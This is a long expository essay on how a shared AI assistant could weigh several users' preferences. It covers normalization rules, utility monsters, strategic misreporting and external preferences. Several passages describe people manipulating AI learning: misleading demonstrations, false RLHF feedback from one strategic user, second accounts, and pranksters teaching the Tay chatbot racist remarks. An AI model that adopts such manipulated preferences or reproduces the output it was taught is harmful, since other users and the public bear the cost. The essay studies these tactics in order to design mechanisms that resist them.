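Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no rule for combining people's rankings can satisfy five conditions at once. The group's ranking must be complete, be transitive and respect unanimity, nobody may be a dictator, and the ranking of the options on offer must not depend on what people think of other options (the independence of irrelevant alternatives).

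Normalization rules violate or weaken this condition because, to tell from preferences alone whether Alice prefers x to y more strongly than Bob prefers y to x, we have to look at how each of them compares x and y with something else. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) begin *Relative Utilitarianism* with a quotation that makes this point.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* illustrates this with an example by Pearce. Four of five kindergarten children prefer x to y, and the fifth prefers y. Under x, the four get 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000, and the fifth dies of an illness that y would cure. Adding options in which one of the other four dies instead lets us express what is at stake. If dying is worth 0 to each child and 1,001 toys are worth 1, then 1,000 toys are worth very nearly 1. The total is 4 for x and almost 5 for y. The extra options don't have to be available, but without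 them we would have only a vote of four to one.

### Equal ranges

Relative utilitarianism gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and best option a utility of 1, then adds. In symbols, the rule replaces u(x) with

(u(x) − min u) / (max u − min u).

The outings table already used this scale, so with equal weights the rule books the museum.

To derive the rule, *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* assumes the expected-utility axioms for everyone, strong Pareto, and anonymity, which means that swapping people's preferences doesn't change the assistant's ranking. It also assumes that adding or removing what it calls a comparable option doesn't change how the assistant ranks the rest of the menu. An option is comparable to a set of others if each person considers it exactly as good as some lottery over that set, although the lottery may differ from person to person.

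To see the main idea of the proof for Alice and Bob, suppose the only outings are the concert, which Alice likes best and Bob likes least, and the hike, which Bob likes best and Alice likes least. If Alice and Bob swapped preferences, the result would be the original problem with the names of the outings exchanged. By anonymity, the swap makes no difference, and the conditions imply that the outings' names don't matter here either. The assistant therefore can't prefer either outing. Now add the museum and the boat trip. Both are comparable, so the assistant must still be indifferent between the concert and the hike. By Harsanyi's theorem it maximizes a weighted sum, and on the 0-to-1 scales the concert scores w1 and the hike scores w2, so the weights are equal.

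If a menu has no such pair of opposite extremes, the proof temporarily adds one and then removes it. This step requires at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people, or eight for Alice and Bob. With fewer than five possible options, other rules also meet the conditions.

Dhillon and Mertens had derived the rule in 1999 from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. They mainly drop the requirement that the group's ranking ignore how strongly people prefer things. Their version lets the assistant disregard an option only if it is redundant, meaning that a single lottery over the other options is exactly as good for everybody. The boat trip is redundant, because a coin toss between the concert and the hike is just as good for both people. The museum isn't, because no lottery over the other outings is worth 0.8 to Alice and 0.3 to Bob. This weaker condition makes the proof much harder, and the result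 doesn't cover groups in which some people have identical or opposite preferences.

Other papers derive the same rule in different ways. Börgers and Choo (2017) start from the trade-offs that a planner's choices reveal, such as how much of Alice's normalized utility the planner would give up for a little more of Bob's. Karni (1998) and Segal (2000) each use a single profile. Their results need not conflict with Mongin's view that equal treatment requires many profiles, because an axiom can require equal treatment within one profile if it specifies directly which gains count as equal. For example, the axiom could treat moving ten percentage points of probability from Alice's worst outing to her best as equal to doing the same for Bob.

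The rule treats the whole distance from worst outcome to best as the same size for everyone, even if Bob barely minds where he goes and Alice minds a great deal.

### Ranges compared with money

Economists more often add up gains in money, which can give a different answer. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* considers a company that sells one product to equal numbers of students and adults. The paper measures each group's benefit as the difference between what its members were willing to pay and what they paid.

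| | Students' benefit | Adults' benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students pay $20, adults pay $35 | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 |
| Everyone pays $30 | $2,500 | $80,000 | $82,500 |

A single price gives the higher total in money. In this example the product costs nothing to make, and if the company gave it away, students would gain $40,000 and adults $245,000. Moving from separate prices to a single price cuts the students' gain from 25% of their amount to about 6%, but raises the adults' gain only from 25% of theirs to about 33%. Relative utilitarianism therefore favours separate prices, unless students make up less than about 29% of the customers.

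When gains are added up in money, the result also depends on the choice of money as the unit. Suppose Alice would pay £30 for a free hour and Bob would pay £5. The assistant can give Alice a free hour or give Bob £20. Alice's gain is larger in pounds (30 against 20), but Bob's is larger in hours (4 against 1). The paper proves that this kind of total can't treat all goods alike, and gives this as the reason to prefer ranges.

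### A choice of dinner

Range scaling also has a weakness. Suppose Alice and Bob are choosing between three restaurants (A, B and C) and staying at home (D).

| Option | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

Both scales already run from 0 to 1, so range scaling gives B a total of 1.1 and A a total of 1, and the assistant books B.

Now a fourth restaurant, E, opens. It is worth 0 to Alice and −1 to Bob, because its food makes him ill. An assistant that respects strong Pareto would never book E, since staying at home is better for Bob and no worse for Alice. But E changes Bob's range, which now runs from −1 to 1. After rescaling, A and D are worth 0.5 to him, B and C are worth 1, and E is worth 0. The total is 1.5 for A and 1.1 for B, so adding E makes the assistant book A instead of B, even though Bob prefers B.

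Choosing A over B gives Alice 0.9 more utility and Bob 1 less, so on the original utility numbers, the assistant prefers A to B whenever Alice's weight is more than 1.11 times Bob's. Range scaling first set the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's at 1, and adding E raised it to 2.

### Equal variance

A single extreme option matters less if the scale depends on all of them. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord propose this in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They are interested in people who disagree and also in a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, since the theories' scales are as hard to compare as people's. For both problems they recommend giving everyone's utilities the same variance, which they think most plausibly gives each person or theory an equal say. The rule replaces u(x) with

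(u(x) − m) / s,

where m is the person's average utility over the options and s is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from m.

For the first four dinners, s is about 0.42 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob. Dividing each person's original utilities by their s gives A a total of about 2.38 and B about 2.24, so the assistant books A. Subtracting the averages would lower every total by the same amount. Alice gets more weight than Bob because most of her utilities are close together.

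With two people, equal variance might count as an equal say because the assistant's total then tracks each person's utility equally closely, as measured by correlation. Across the four options, range scaling gives a correlation of 0.34 for Alice and 0.61 for Bob, so the total follows Bob more closely. Equal variance gives 0.48 for both. Unless two people agree or disagree completely, these correlations are equal only when the variances are. With three or more people, equal variance doesn't guarantee equal correlations.

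The variance depends on how we list the options. Suppose the assistant finds a second table at restaurant A and lists it as a separate option, with the same utilities as the first. Alice's s rises to about 0.47 and Bob's falls slightly to 0.49. The total is now about 2.11 for A and 2.25 for B, so the assistant switches from A to B. The forum post *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* includes indifference to such cloning among the properties it uses to compare normalization rules. We could prevent the problem here by counting each copy as half an option, but someone would then have to decide whether two similar restaurants are also partly copies.

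The post also describes max–mean scaling, which makes the distance from a person's average option to their best one equal to 1. On this rule, what counts as equal is how much each person would gain if they could choose the dinner themselves instead of leaving it to a random draw. Here is Alice's weight divided by Bob's under all three rules, with the assistant's choice:

| Options listed | Equal ranges | Equal variance | Max–mean |
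|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1.00, books B | 1.19, books A | 0.69, books B |
| A, B, C, D, E | 2.00, books A | 1.91, books A | 1.03, books B |
| A, B, C, D and a copy of A | 1.00, books B | 1.03, books B | 1.03, books B |

Under max–mean scaling, the assistant books B every time, but only by coincidence. The ratio of the weights changes under this rule too, and with a slightly different B the assistant's choice would have changed.

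Ecoffet and Lehman adapted equal variance to reinforcement learning, where a system faces a new set of possible actions in each situation. The system's designer must decide which situations to include in the variance. In the earlier example, the concert is worth 1 to Alice on ordinary weekends, the festival is worth 2 to her on festival weekends, and the hike is worth 1 to Bob on both. If the assistant equalizes variance separately for each weekend, Alice and Bob always tie, so the larger stakes on festival weekends make no difference. If it averages each person's variance over both kinds of weekend, Alice's weight is about 0.63 times Bob's. The assistant then books the hike on ordinary weekends and the festival on festival weekends, which is one of the policies that were efficient when judged beforehand.

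### Tonight's menu or a fixed list

In the dinner example, if the assistant scales utilities on tonight's menu, options that nobody wants can change its decision. Scaling them on a fixed, wider list makes its decisions consistent, but someone has to choose the list, and that choice determines who gets more weight. If the list includes E, Bob's weight is half of Alice's every night, even when nobody suggests E.

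*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* derives each version by relaxing a different part of Arrow's framework. Arrow assumed the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and he also implicitly assumed that the ranking of two options never depends on what else is on the menu. If we relax only the implicit assumption, utilities must run from 0 to 1 on the menu. If we relax only independence, they must run from 0 to 1 on the set of everything possible in that setting.

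Fairness may depend on which options are available, as politeness does in Sen's example of a guest who leaves the last apple in the basket but takes one if there are two. The paper recommends the menu version for bargaining, where people divide up what they can achieve together. But the menu version gives a bad result in Pearce's kindergarten, where the fifth child dies if x is chosen. When only x and y are on the menu, each child's preferred option is worth 1 and the other 0, so x wins by four to one.

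The menu version can also go wrong over a series of decisions. Suppose the assistant considers the restaurants two at a time. Alice and Bob disagree about B and A, so each option scores 1 and the assistant may switch from B to A. They also disagree about A and C, so it may then switch from A to C. C is worse than B for Alice and no better for Bob. The paper recommends the fixed version for policymakers partly because they often face yes-or-no decisions one after another. An assistant that makes bookings every week is in a similar position. In the festival example, using separate scales for each weekend left both people worse off, so the case for a fixed list is strong when an assistant serves the same people repeatedly.

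Deciding what should be on the list is harder. If it contains every possible dinner, it includes some that would kill the two people. All the ordinary dinners would then be worth almost 1 to both of them, and each person's weight would depend on how they compare a good dinner with death. The paper warns that a planner who can tailor the context to each case can justify almost any choice, so it recommends using only the whole menu or the whole setting. A developer could also guard against this by publishing a list of ordinary options before anyone knows which decisions will come up. The list would still be somewhat arbitrary, but nobody could adjust it to get a particular restaurant.

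A cleverer formula won't remove the difficulty. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a collaborator of Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, every normalization that satisfies the Pareto condition and has no dictator depends on irrelevant alternatives and gives people some reason to lie. The post concedes that the group's search for a principled rule failed in a certain sense.

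### Just-noticeable differences

Rossella Argenziano and Itzhak Gilboa have studied a rule that doesn't depend on the menu. Its unit is the just-noticeable difference, the smallest improvement a person can reliably detect. Suppose this is 0.05 for Alice on her scale and 0.1 for Bob on his. Then one unit on Alice's scale contains 20 noticeable steps and one on Bob's contains 10, so Alice gets twice Bob's weight and the assistant books A. This doesn't change if E opens or A has a second table.

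This rule gives the smallest difference each person can notice the same weight, which favours people who make fine distinctions. A wine expert who can tell thirty bottles apart gets more influence over the choice of wine than a friend who can tell three apart, even if the friend would enjoy a good bottle just as much.

The rule is close to current practice. We could call a utility gap noticeable if the person picks the better option 75% of the time. In the usual model of noisy choice, that gap is about 1.1 divided by b, the person's consistency. With b = 10 for Alice and b = 2 for Bob, the noticeable gaps are 0.11 and 0.55, so her weight is five times his. The same ratio arose by accident when a developer set b to 1 for both of them. Developers who do this are measuring everybody in just-noticeable differences, whether or not they mean to. The result gives Bob less influence because he answers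 questions while cooking, which few people would defend.

### Imagining being either person

The comparison could also come from the impartial observer Harsanyi introduced in 1953, who is equally likely to become anyone affected. The observer imagines having each person's tastes as well as their circumstances. The observer's preferences over these prospects are called extended preferences.

If the observer were certain to be Alice, it would make sense to rank lotteries as she does. The observer's utility for being Alice at dinner x is therefore a1u1(x) + c1, an affine rescaling of hers. For being Bob it is a2u2(x) + c2. With an equal chance of being either, the observer maximizes half of

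a1u1(x) + a2u2(x) + c1 + c2.

The constants don't affect any choice, so a1 and a2 are the weights.

To find the weights, we could offer the observer two gambles. In the first, heads means being Alice at restaurant A and tails means being Bob at home. In the second, heads means being Alice at home and tails means being Bob at restaurant C. The gambles differ only in whether Alice or Bob gets an evening worth 1 on their own scale. An observer who is indifferent between the gambles gives Alice and Bob equal weights and so prefers restaurant B. An observer who thinks Alice's evening matters 1.2 times as much as Bob's prefers restaurant A.

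But observers may disagree about the ratio. Alice might put it at 1.2 and Bob at 1. If we accept only the comparisons on which they agree, we can't rank A against B, because the ranking changes at 1.11, which lies between their estimates. If we pick one observer, the comparison between Bob's welfare and Alice's depends on somebody else's preferences, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that a person's welfare depends on that person's own preferences.

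Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, examine whether extended preferences can rescue the view that welfare consists in getting what one wants. They think the idea makes more sense than others have supposed, but they argue that every way of developing it contradicts the ordinary version of that view, provides too few comparisons between people, or has other odd implications. Their criticism applies to a theory of welfare, so a developer who only needs weights could still use the two gambles to ask people what they consider fair, and then average the answers. The resulting weights would reflect those people's moral opinions rather than facts about Alice and Bob.

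### Weights by agreement

Alice and Bob could also settle the weights themselves by agreeing on what the assistant should do in a few sample cases. If they decide that it should be indifferent between A and B, they fix the ratio of the weights at 1.11 for every other dinner too. Agreeing only on "two to one" isn't enough, because that ratio has no meaning without utility scales.

Bargaining theory tries to work out what they would agree to, starting from what each gets if they fail to agree. For this purpose, *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* proposes maximizing the sum of

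(u(x) − d) / (t − d),

where d is what the person gets without an agreement and t is the most they can get from any option that leaves nobody worse off than no agreement would. If Alice and Bob stay at home when they can't agree, E drops out, because Bob would never accept it. The assistant books B whether or not E exists.

This works only because staying at home was the fallback. Suppose Alice can book a table for two at E by herself if they fail to agree, and Bob would feel obliged to go. That leaves her no worse off than staying at home, but it lowers Bob's d to −1. The calculation then includes E again, Bob's weight falls to half of Alice's, and the assistant books A. The rule treats the distance from the fallback to each person's best acceptable option as equal, so it rewards whoever can make the fallback worse for the other. A developer can prevent such threats by fixing the fallback,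 for example by having Alice and Bob choose on alternate nights. But deciding which fallback is fair again requires deciding how much each person should count.

Agreeing on the weights also requires everyone to take part. This works better for two people who share a household assistant than for a million users who will never meet, or for people who are affected by the assistant's choices but were not consulted.

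### Why the choice is a moral one

Each of these rules sets some quantity equal across people: the distance from worst to best, the spread of their utilities, one noticeable step, or whatever an impartial observer or a bargain makes equal. Mongin points out that we can't derive the strength of people's preferences from their VNM utilities by logic or evidence, and that only a normative claim could justify that step. Hammond goes further and defines the comparison itself in moral terms. On his account, saying that Bob's gain is larger than Alice's loss just means that society should make the trade if nobody else is affected.

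Suppose the developer uses equal ranges and then learns that Bob is happy with almost any dinner, whereas Alice has been looking forward to restaurant A for months. Whether the assistant should now give Alice more weight depends on why the developer chose equal ranges. The new evidence should change the weights if equal ranges were a rough guess at how much each person cares, but not if they were meant to give each user the same influence without having to prove how much they care. Both aims are reasonable for a shared assistant, and both lead to equal ranges when the developer has no evidence of how much each person cares.

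## Utility monsters and exaggerated claims

Suppose Bob tells the assistant that the hike is worth 100 to him, while Alice rates no outing above 1. Bob may really gain far more from a hike than Alice gains from any outing. He may just use bigger numbers, like someone who counts in pence instead of pounds. Or he may be exaggerating to get his way. The assistant receives the same report in all three cases, and if it adds up the numbers without adjusting them, it books the hike. Booking the hike is reasonable if Bob really gains that much. If he uses different units, the assistant should convert them, and if he is exaggerating, it shouldn't reward him for it.

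### Nozick's monster

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being that really gains enormously more utility from any sacrifice by other people than they lose. A utilitarian who wants the highest total utility must give the monster everything, which Nozick considered unacceptable.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't by itself imply that an assistant should give all its time to a utility monster. Suppose an hour of the assistant's time is worth 100 to Bob and 1 to Alice, however many hours they have already had. With equal weights, Bob gets every hour. If Bob's weight is 0.005 and Alice's is 1, an hour adds 0.5 to the weighted sum if it goes to him and 1 if it goes to her, so Alice gets every hour. An assistant using either set of weights satisfies the theorem's premises. A comment under *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it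 means for CEV* similarly points out that the monster no longer acts as one if we multiply its utility function by a small enough coefficient. In the theorem, intensity enters only through the weights. Nozick's objection therefore also requires that people's utilities be on a common scale and that everyone have the same weight on it.

We could block the objection by denying that anyone can compare utilities between people. Barta (2024), in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, finds this reply inadequate, partly because anyone choosing between options often has to act as though utilities were comparable. An assistant with one free hour and two users has to make such a choice.

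Giving Bob's utility a small coefficient is a good remedy if he merely uses bigger numbers, but it makes the assistant ignore a real need if he does gain more.

### When one person really gains more

One utilitarian reply is that extra resources bring diminishing returns, so even a monster would leave something for others, though possibly very little. Suppose we can measure welfare on a common scale, and h hours of help give Alice a welfare of √h and Bob k√h. Total welfare is highest when Bob gets k² times as many hours as Alice, because one more minute would then add the same amount to either person's welfare. If k is 3 and there are 100 hours, he gets 90 and she gets 10. If k is 10, he gets about 99 and she gets about 1.

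Diminishing returns offer more protection in a large population. If a billion other people had Alice's welfare function, Bob would need a k of about 32,000 to get half of the hours. Derek Parfit made a similar reply to Nozick in 1984. He argued that the monster's life would have to be millions of times as good as any life we know for the best outcome to leave billions of people on starvation rations. We can't imagine such a life, so Parfit doubted that our reaction to the example is strong evidence.

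Ponthiere (2024), in *Are long-lived persons utility monsters?*, objects that a monster needn't have a wonderful life. Maximising a sum of utilities gives each extra unit of a resource to whoever would gain most from it, however well off they already are. If k is 10 and we subtract 200 from Bob's welfare, he is worse off than Alice under every division of the hours, but the total is still highest when he gets 99 of them. Ponthiere defines a monster by what is left for everyone else, as a fraction S of an equal share. Here Alice gets about one hour instead of 50, so S is about 2%. Ponthiere considers it an ethical question how small S must be before we call Bob a monster.

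The division looks less objectionable, though, if Bob is the worse-off person. If he is in severe pain and each hour of help relieves it, many people would want him to have most of the hours. In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell imagines a being that cannot die and suffers immensely at every moment. Resources that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this being a year of agony. Chappell thinks it plausible that we should give the being all unowned resources, even though this puts one individual's interests above everyone else's.

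If that is right, something else must explain why Nozick's example seems so damning. Chappell suggests that we may fail to imagine a being whose welfare has no upper limit, and instead picture one that gains only a little from our sacrifice. Alternatively, we may think benefits matter more to people who are badly off, and Nozick's monster is not badly off. Chappell admits that the utilitarian answer is much less obvious when people must give up what they already have, including their lives.

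A referee suggested a case to Chappell that resembles a shared assistant more closely. One individual has a welfare of −220 and nine others have −200. There are ten units of help, and each adds 2 to the worst-off individual's welfare or 1 to anyone else's. Giving all ten to the worst-off individual adds 20 and puts everybody at −200, while giving one to each adds only 11. Some people would still prefer to give one to each. Chappell disagrees, arguing that identical treatment isn't fair when needs differ. But if ten users pay the same subscription, each can reasonably expect some help from the assistant, whatever the others need.

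It also matters whether Bob's need is limited. If 30 hours of help cured him, Alice could have the remaining hours. Barta accepts utility monsters that can be satisfied, since they only delay help for others. Artificial beings might have no such limit, and Barta thinks it is probably possible to create sentient ones. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that digital minds could get much more welfare than humans from the same resources, and that copying could make them very numerous. For a shared assistant, this would matter only if such minds were among its principals.

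### Strangers in greater need

An assistant can neglect its owner even if no one is a utility monster. The slides for Russell's talk list "the Somalia problem" just after Nozick's monsters. SuperSummary's study guide to *Human Compatible* describes the worry that a machine that treats everyone equally may abandon its owner to help strangers in greater need. Suppose an hour of the assistant's help adds 1 to Alice's welfare and 50 to the welfare of someone without clean water. An assistant that weights their welfare equally would leave Alice to help that person, and if millions of people are in the same position, it may never return to helping her.

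Each of these strangers has an ordinary capacity for welfare, but they can take all the assistant's time because there are so many of them. Ponthiere calls a group that captures almost everything like this a collective utility monster. Diminishing returns now put Alice at a disadvantage, because she already has most of what she needs.

A utilitarian developer might still allow some loyalty to the buyer for practical reasons. Few people would buy an assistant that left on its first day to help strangers. If Alice would accept one that spent a tenth of its time on strangers, that design would help them more than a perfectly impartial one that she refused to buy.

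The theorem permits loyalty too, since the developer chooses who the principals are and may give them unequal weights. But if Alice is the only principal, the assistant has no reason not to delay a stranger's plane for the sake of her dinner. Including strangers and giving her more than 50 times their weight would keep the assistant working for her, but it would also let the assistant do 50 units of harm to a stranger to gain 1 unit for her. A single weight can't express the view, held by many people, that Alice may keep her assistant's help for herself but may not use it to hurt others.

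Nozick's own answer was a side constraint, a limit on what we may do to one person for the benefit of others. This would protect the stranger from harm. Barta objects that a side constraint doesn't explain why we must sometimes make sacrifices to help others, such as getting wet to save a drowning child. So even with a constraint against harm, the developer has to decide how much help the assistant owes to people who don't own it.

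### Exaggerated numbers

If the assistant simply adds up the utilities people report, anyone can get their favorite outing by multiplying their own utilities by a large enough constant, as long as the others' reports stay the same. With the true utilities for the four outings, the museum has the highest sum, 1.1. If Bob multiplies his by 1.2, the hike scores 1.2 and the museum 1.16, so he gets the hike. Alice can respond by doubling hers, which puts the concert at 2, ahead of the museum at 1.96.

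The assistant can't detect this from Bob's choices. It isn't even clear that he has lied, unless someone has told him what one unit means.

Range scaling removes any such constant. But people can still misreport the options in between. Suppose Alice and Bob are choosing one of four films:

| Film | Alice | Bob | Sum | Alice's false report | Sum with false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
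| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both are honest, the assistant picks B. By reporting 0.3 for B, Alice gets A instead. She gains 0.4 and Bob loses 0.6.

Bob can get B chosen again by reporting 0 for A and 1 for B. If Alice then lowers her report for B to 0, films A, B and C all tie at 1. The reports now contain only zeros and ones, so the assistant can no longer identify B as the best compromise. In general, if Alice knows what everyone else will report, her best chance of getting a particular film is to report 1 for it and 0 for all the others.

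The assistant could use gambles to discourage Alice from lying about B, though not from changing her scale. On an evening when she is watching alone, it could draw a chance p at random between 0 and 1. If p is above her reported number for B, she gets A with probability p and C otherwise. If not, she gets B. Reporting honestly is best for her on these evenings, because she then gets the gamble only when she prefers it to B. But a report just under 0.4 is enough to get her A on a shared evening, and it lowers her utility by about 0.02 on average each time she watches alone. It would take at least 20 evenings alone to cancel the 0.4 she gains from one shared evening.

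The assistant could instead charge people for the effect of their reports on others. Alice's lie lowers Bob's utility by 0.6, so she would have no reason to tell it if it raised her bill by the equivalent of 0.6. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism is a well-known scheme of this kind. It requires putting a price on utility, and Fickinger and colleagues warn that willingness to pay is a poor guide to utility when people have unequal wealth.

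### Second accounts and planted options

Alice can also get film A by opening a second account and entering her true utilities in both, which gives A a score of 2.1 and B a score of 1.9. Range scaling doesn't help, because it treats each account as a separate person. Checking identities would stop this, but it wouldn't stop Alice from inviting a real friend who shares her tastes. In a more extreme version of the problem, described in Mennen's post, an AI serves a changing population, and people have reason to create, destroy or modify others to make the total more favourable to themselves.

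Alice can also stretch Bob's range on purpose, as happened by accident with restaurant E. If she suggests a horror film that is worth 0 to her and −1 to Bob, A scores 1.55 after rescaling and B scores 1.45, so she gets A even though every number is true.

Bob's best defence is to hide how much he hates the horror film. If he reports 0 for it, his scale doesn't change and the assistant picks B again. So range scaling can give people a reason to understate their dislikes as well as to exaggerate them. Fixing the list of options in advance prevents this tactic, but it doesn't stop anyone from using a second account.

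### Making it costly to mislead

People lose very little by lying to the assistant if they only have to type in numbers. In two 2020 papers, Fickinger and colleagues examine what happens when people instead show what they want through actions whose results affect them.

Fickinger and colleagues start from two theorems by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. A decision rule is straightforward if each person has a way of acting that is best for them whatever the others do. In 1973 Gibbard proved that a straightforward rule without randomness either restricts the outcome to two possibilities or gives one person the choice. In 1978 he proved that randomness adds little, because under certain conditions a straightforward rule can only be a mixture of rules that allow two outcomes and rules that let one person choose from a set of lotteries. Fickinger and colleagues show that these limits apply to a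 robot that learns from demonstrations, if the demonstrations themselves matter little to the people giving them.

Fickinger and colleagues also show that such a robot is easy to mislead. One standard method infers a single reward from everyone's demonstrations, so that the robot's behaviour matches their average. Suppose Alice wants to spend five hours of a weekend trip in museums and Bob wants three. If both demonstrate honestly, the robot plans for four. If Bob spends only one hour in museums during his demonstration, the average falls to the three hours he wants. They prove that a computer can find the best misleading demonstration in polynomial time, so the work doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem.

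In a simulation on a small grid, whether one person gained by misleading the robot depended on what the other person wanted. An honest demonstration was best when both valued the same thing, but misleading the robot worked better when the other person cared only about something the first didn't value at all.

#### Taking turns with the robot

In the July paper, Fickinger and colleagues study what they call a bandit setting, in which people take turns operating a robot. Each person knows how much they value every option. The robot sees what they choose but not how much they enjoy it. It then makes one choice for everyone.

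Suppose Alice and Bob each get seven turns to pick a film, and the options and their values are the same every time. Whenever Alice picks something other than A, she loses at least 0.4. The robot's final choice is worth at most 1 to her, so three misleading turns would cost more than they could possibly gain. For Bob, who loses at least 0.3 each time, four would. Each of them will therefore pick their real favourite on most turns. In general, a strategy that is honest less than a fraction γ of the time is always worse than an honest one if the number of turns exceeds

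R / ((1 − γ)Δ),

where R is the value of the person's favourite option and Δ is the gap between that and the next best. To rule out strategies in which Alice is honest less than 90% of the time, the robot would have to give her more than 25 turns.

But knowing people's favourites isn't enough to maximize the sum. If Alice always picks A and Bob always picks C, the robot never learns that B is the best compromise. Although a robot that learns this way from one person loses no welfare, Fickinger and colleagues prove that one that learns from several people can keep losing welfare at a steady rate for as long as it runs, even if everyone chooses perfectly.

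They therefore propose a different procedure, in which the robot carries out a person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before. People who prefer to have good things sooner will then pick options in order of preference. In the December paper's version, half the time the robot stops early and picks an option at random. Otherwise it gives each person's first choice a score of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, adds up the scores, and chooses each option with probability proportional to its total. For the four films, B would have about a 25% chance, no better than picking at random every time. The procedure's advantage is that, even in the worst case, the ratio of the best possible sum to the expected sum grows no faster than √(M log M) as the number of options M increases.

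#### The collegial condition

The December paper gives a general condition for honesty. Fickinger and colleagues call a situation "collegial" if people get enough of their reward from their own actions instead of the robot's. Suppose the results of Alice's demonstration matter β times as much to her as the robot's later choice. If rewards run from 0 to M, and γ now stands for the smallest gap between anyone's best option and their next best, then honesty is the best policy under any decision rule when

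β > M/γ.

This is easy to check for one demonstration and one later choice. In the film example, M is 1 and γ is 0.3, so β has to be above about 3.3. Bob then loses more than 1 by picking anything but his favourite, and he can gain at most 1 from the robot's choice. If Alice rated her second-best film at 0.99, nearly as good as her favourite, β would have to be above 100.

A smaller β still helps. Suppose Alice and two other people vote on three films, ties break at random, and each person's utilities add up to 1. If one of the others votes for Alice's second choice and the other for her third, an honest vote produces a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average. Voting for her second choice secures that film, which is better for her if it is worth more than 1/3 to her, as it is for a third of all possible utilities. Now suppose that each person also watches the film they vote for,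 and that this matters as much to them as the group's film. An honest vote is then worth u1 + 1/3 to Alice and a dishonest one 2u2, where u1 and u2 are her utilities for her first and second choices. The dishonest vote is now better for her for only a ninth of possible utilities. The July paper gave the share that demonstrations protect as one-ninth, but the difference between a third and a ninth is two-ninths.

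Fickinger and colleagues discuss Tay as a real example of manipulation. Microsoft released this chatbot on Twitter in 2016 and designed it to learn from people's tweets. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. They used both extreme messages and large numbers of messages, but the paper addresses only the first tactic. Fickinger and colleagues think the problem wouldn't have occurred if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages would have had worse consequences for the senders. But people also hide harmless opinions from their employers. Consequences encourage honesty only if they come from the choice the assistant is meant to learn about, as they do when someone has to watch the film they picked.

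The collegial condition is also hardest to meet where manipulation matters most. It requires people's own actions to matter more to them than what the assistant does afterwards. It may hold for an assistant that picks one film after watching its users for a month, but not for one that manages their finances for years based on a short questionnaire.

### Strategic feedback on language models

The problem also affects the usual way of training language models on people's judgments. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) call a method strategyproof if nobody can gain by giving false feedback. They show that existing methods are not strategyproof, and that one strategic person among k can cause substantial misalignment. They also find that any strategyproof method must perform k times worse than the best policy. If the assistant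 picks a user at random and does what that person wants, nobody has a reason to lie, but the loss can be large. With the four films, this rule leads to A or C and an expected sum of 1.05, compared with 1.3 for B. With k users, the expected sum can be as low as about 1/k of the best one. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a "pessimistic median" algorithm that is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best policy as the numbers of people and samples grow, provided that the data cover enough of the relevant behaviour. A median can help on the museum trip if a third traveller wants four hours there. The median of three, four and five is four, and it stays at four if Bob claims to want none. But when only Alice and Bob are travelling, the usual median of their two numbers is the average, so Bob can shift it as easily as before.

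## Preferences about other people's lives

Adding up people's preferences can cause problems even when everyone reports them honestly, because some are external preferences, meaning preferences about what happens to other people or what they do. For example, Bob may want Alice to enjoy her Saturday, to give up reading thrillers, or to have a miserable time. His objection to thrillers is also meddlesome, since what Alice reads is her own business, and his wish for her to be miserable is antisocial. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list antisocial preferences among the known challenges for AI systems that follow human preferences.

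Let V_Alice and V_Bob stand for how well each person's own life goes, and suppose for now that we can measure both on one scale. Bob's total utility is

U_Bob = V_Bob + cV_Alice,

where c is how much he cares about Alice's welfare compared with his own. If Alice cares only about her own life, an assistant with equal weights maximizes

U_Alice + U_Bob = V_Bob + (1 + c)V_Alice.

With c = 0.5, the assistant counts Alice's welfare 1.5 times. With c = −0.5 it counts her welfare half, and with c = −1.5 it works against her. Suppose the assistant has 100 hours of help to divide, and h hours give either person a welfare of √h:

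| Bob's c | Weight on Alice's welfare | Alice's hours | Bob's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 69 | 31 |
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 80 |
| −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 100 |

Bob loses 19 hours by being kind and gains 30 or more by being hostile. Even the kind Bob gets more total utility from the equal split (10.6) than from the 69:31 split (9.7), so he would do better to hide his affection. Rohin Shah, summarizing *Human Compatible*, describes a similar unfairness when each person has a separate assistant. If Harriet is running late for a meeting with Ivan, her assistant might arrange for Ivan to be even later. People who care about others would not want such plans, so they gain less from their assistants.

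Even mild hostility can make the weight on someone's welfare negative if enough people share it. If 150 users each have c = −0.01 towards Alice, the weight on her welfare is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, the same as with one user at −1.5. The philosopher R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism by arguing that we are very unlikely to meet a real case in which giving in to hatred maximizes utility. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, replies that however mild the hatred is, a large enough majority can outweigh any minority. Discounting hostile preferences would only raise the number of users needed for the same effect (from 150 to 300 if the assistant halved them), so Chang thinks a liberal theory must exclude these preferences completely.

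### The case for laundering

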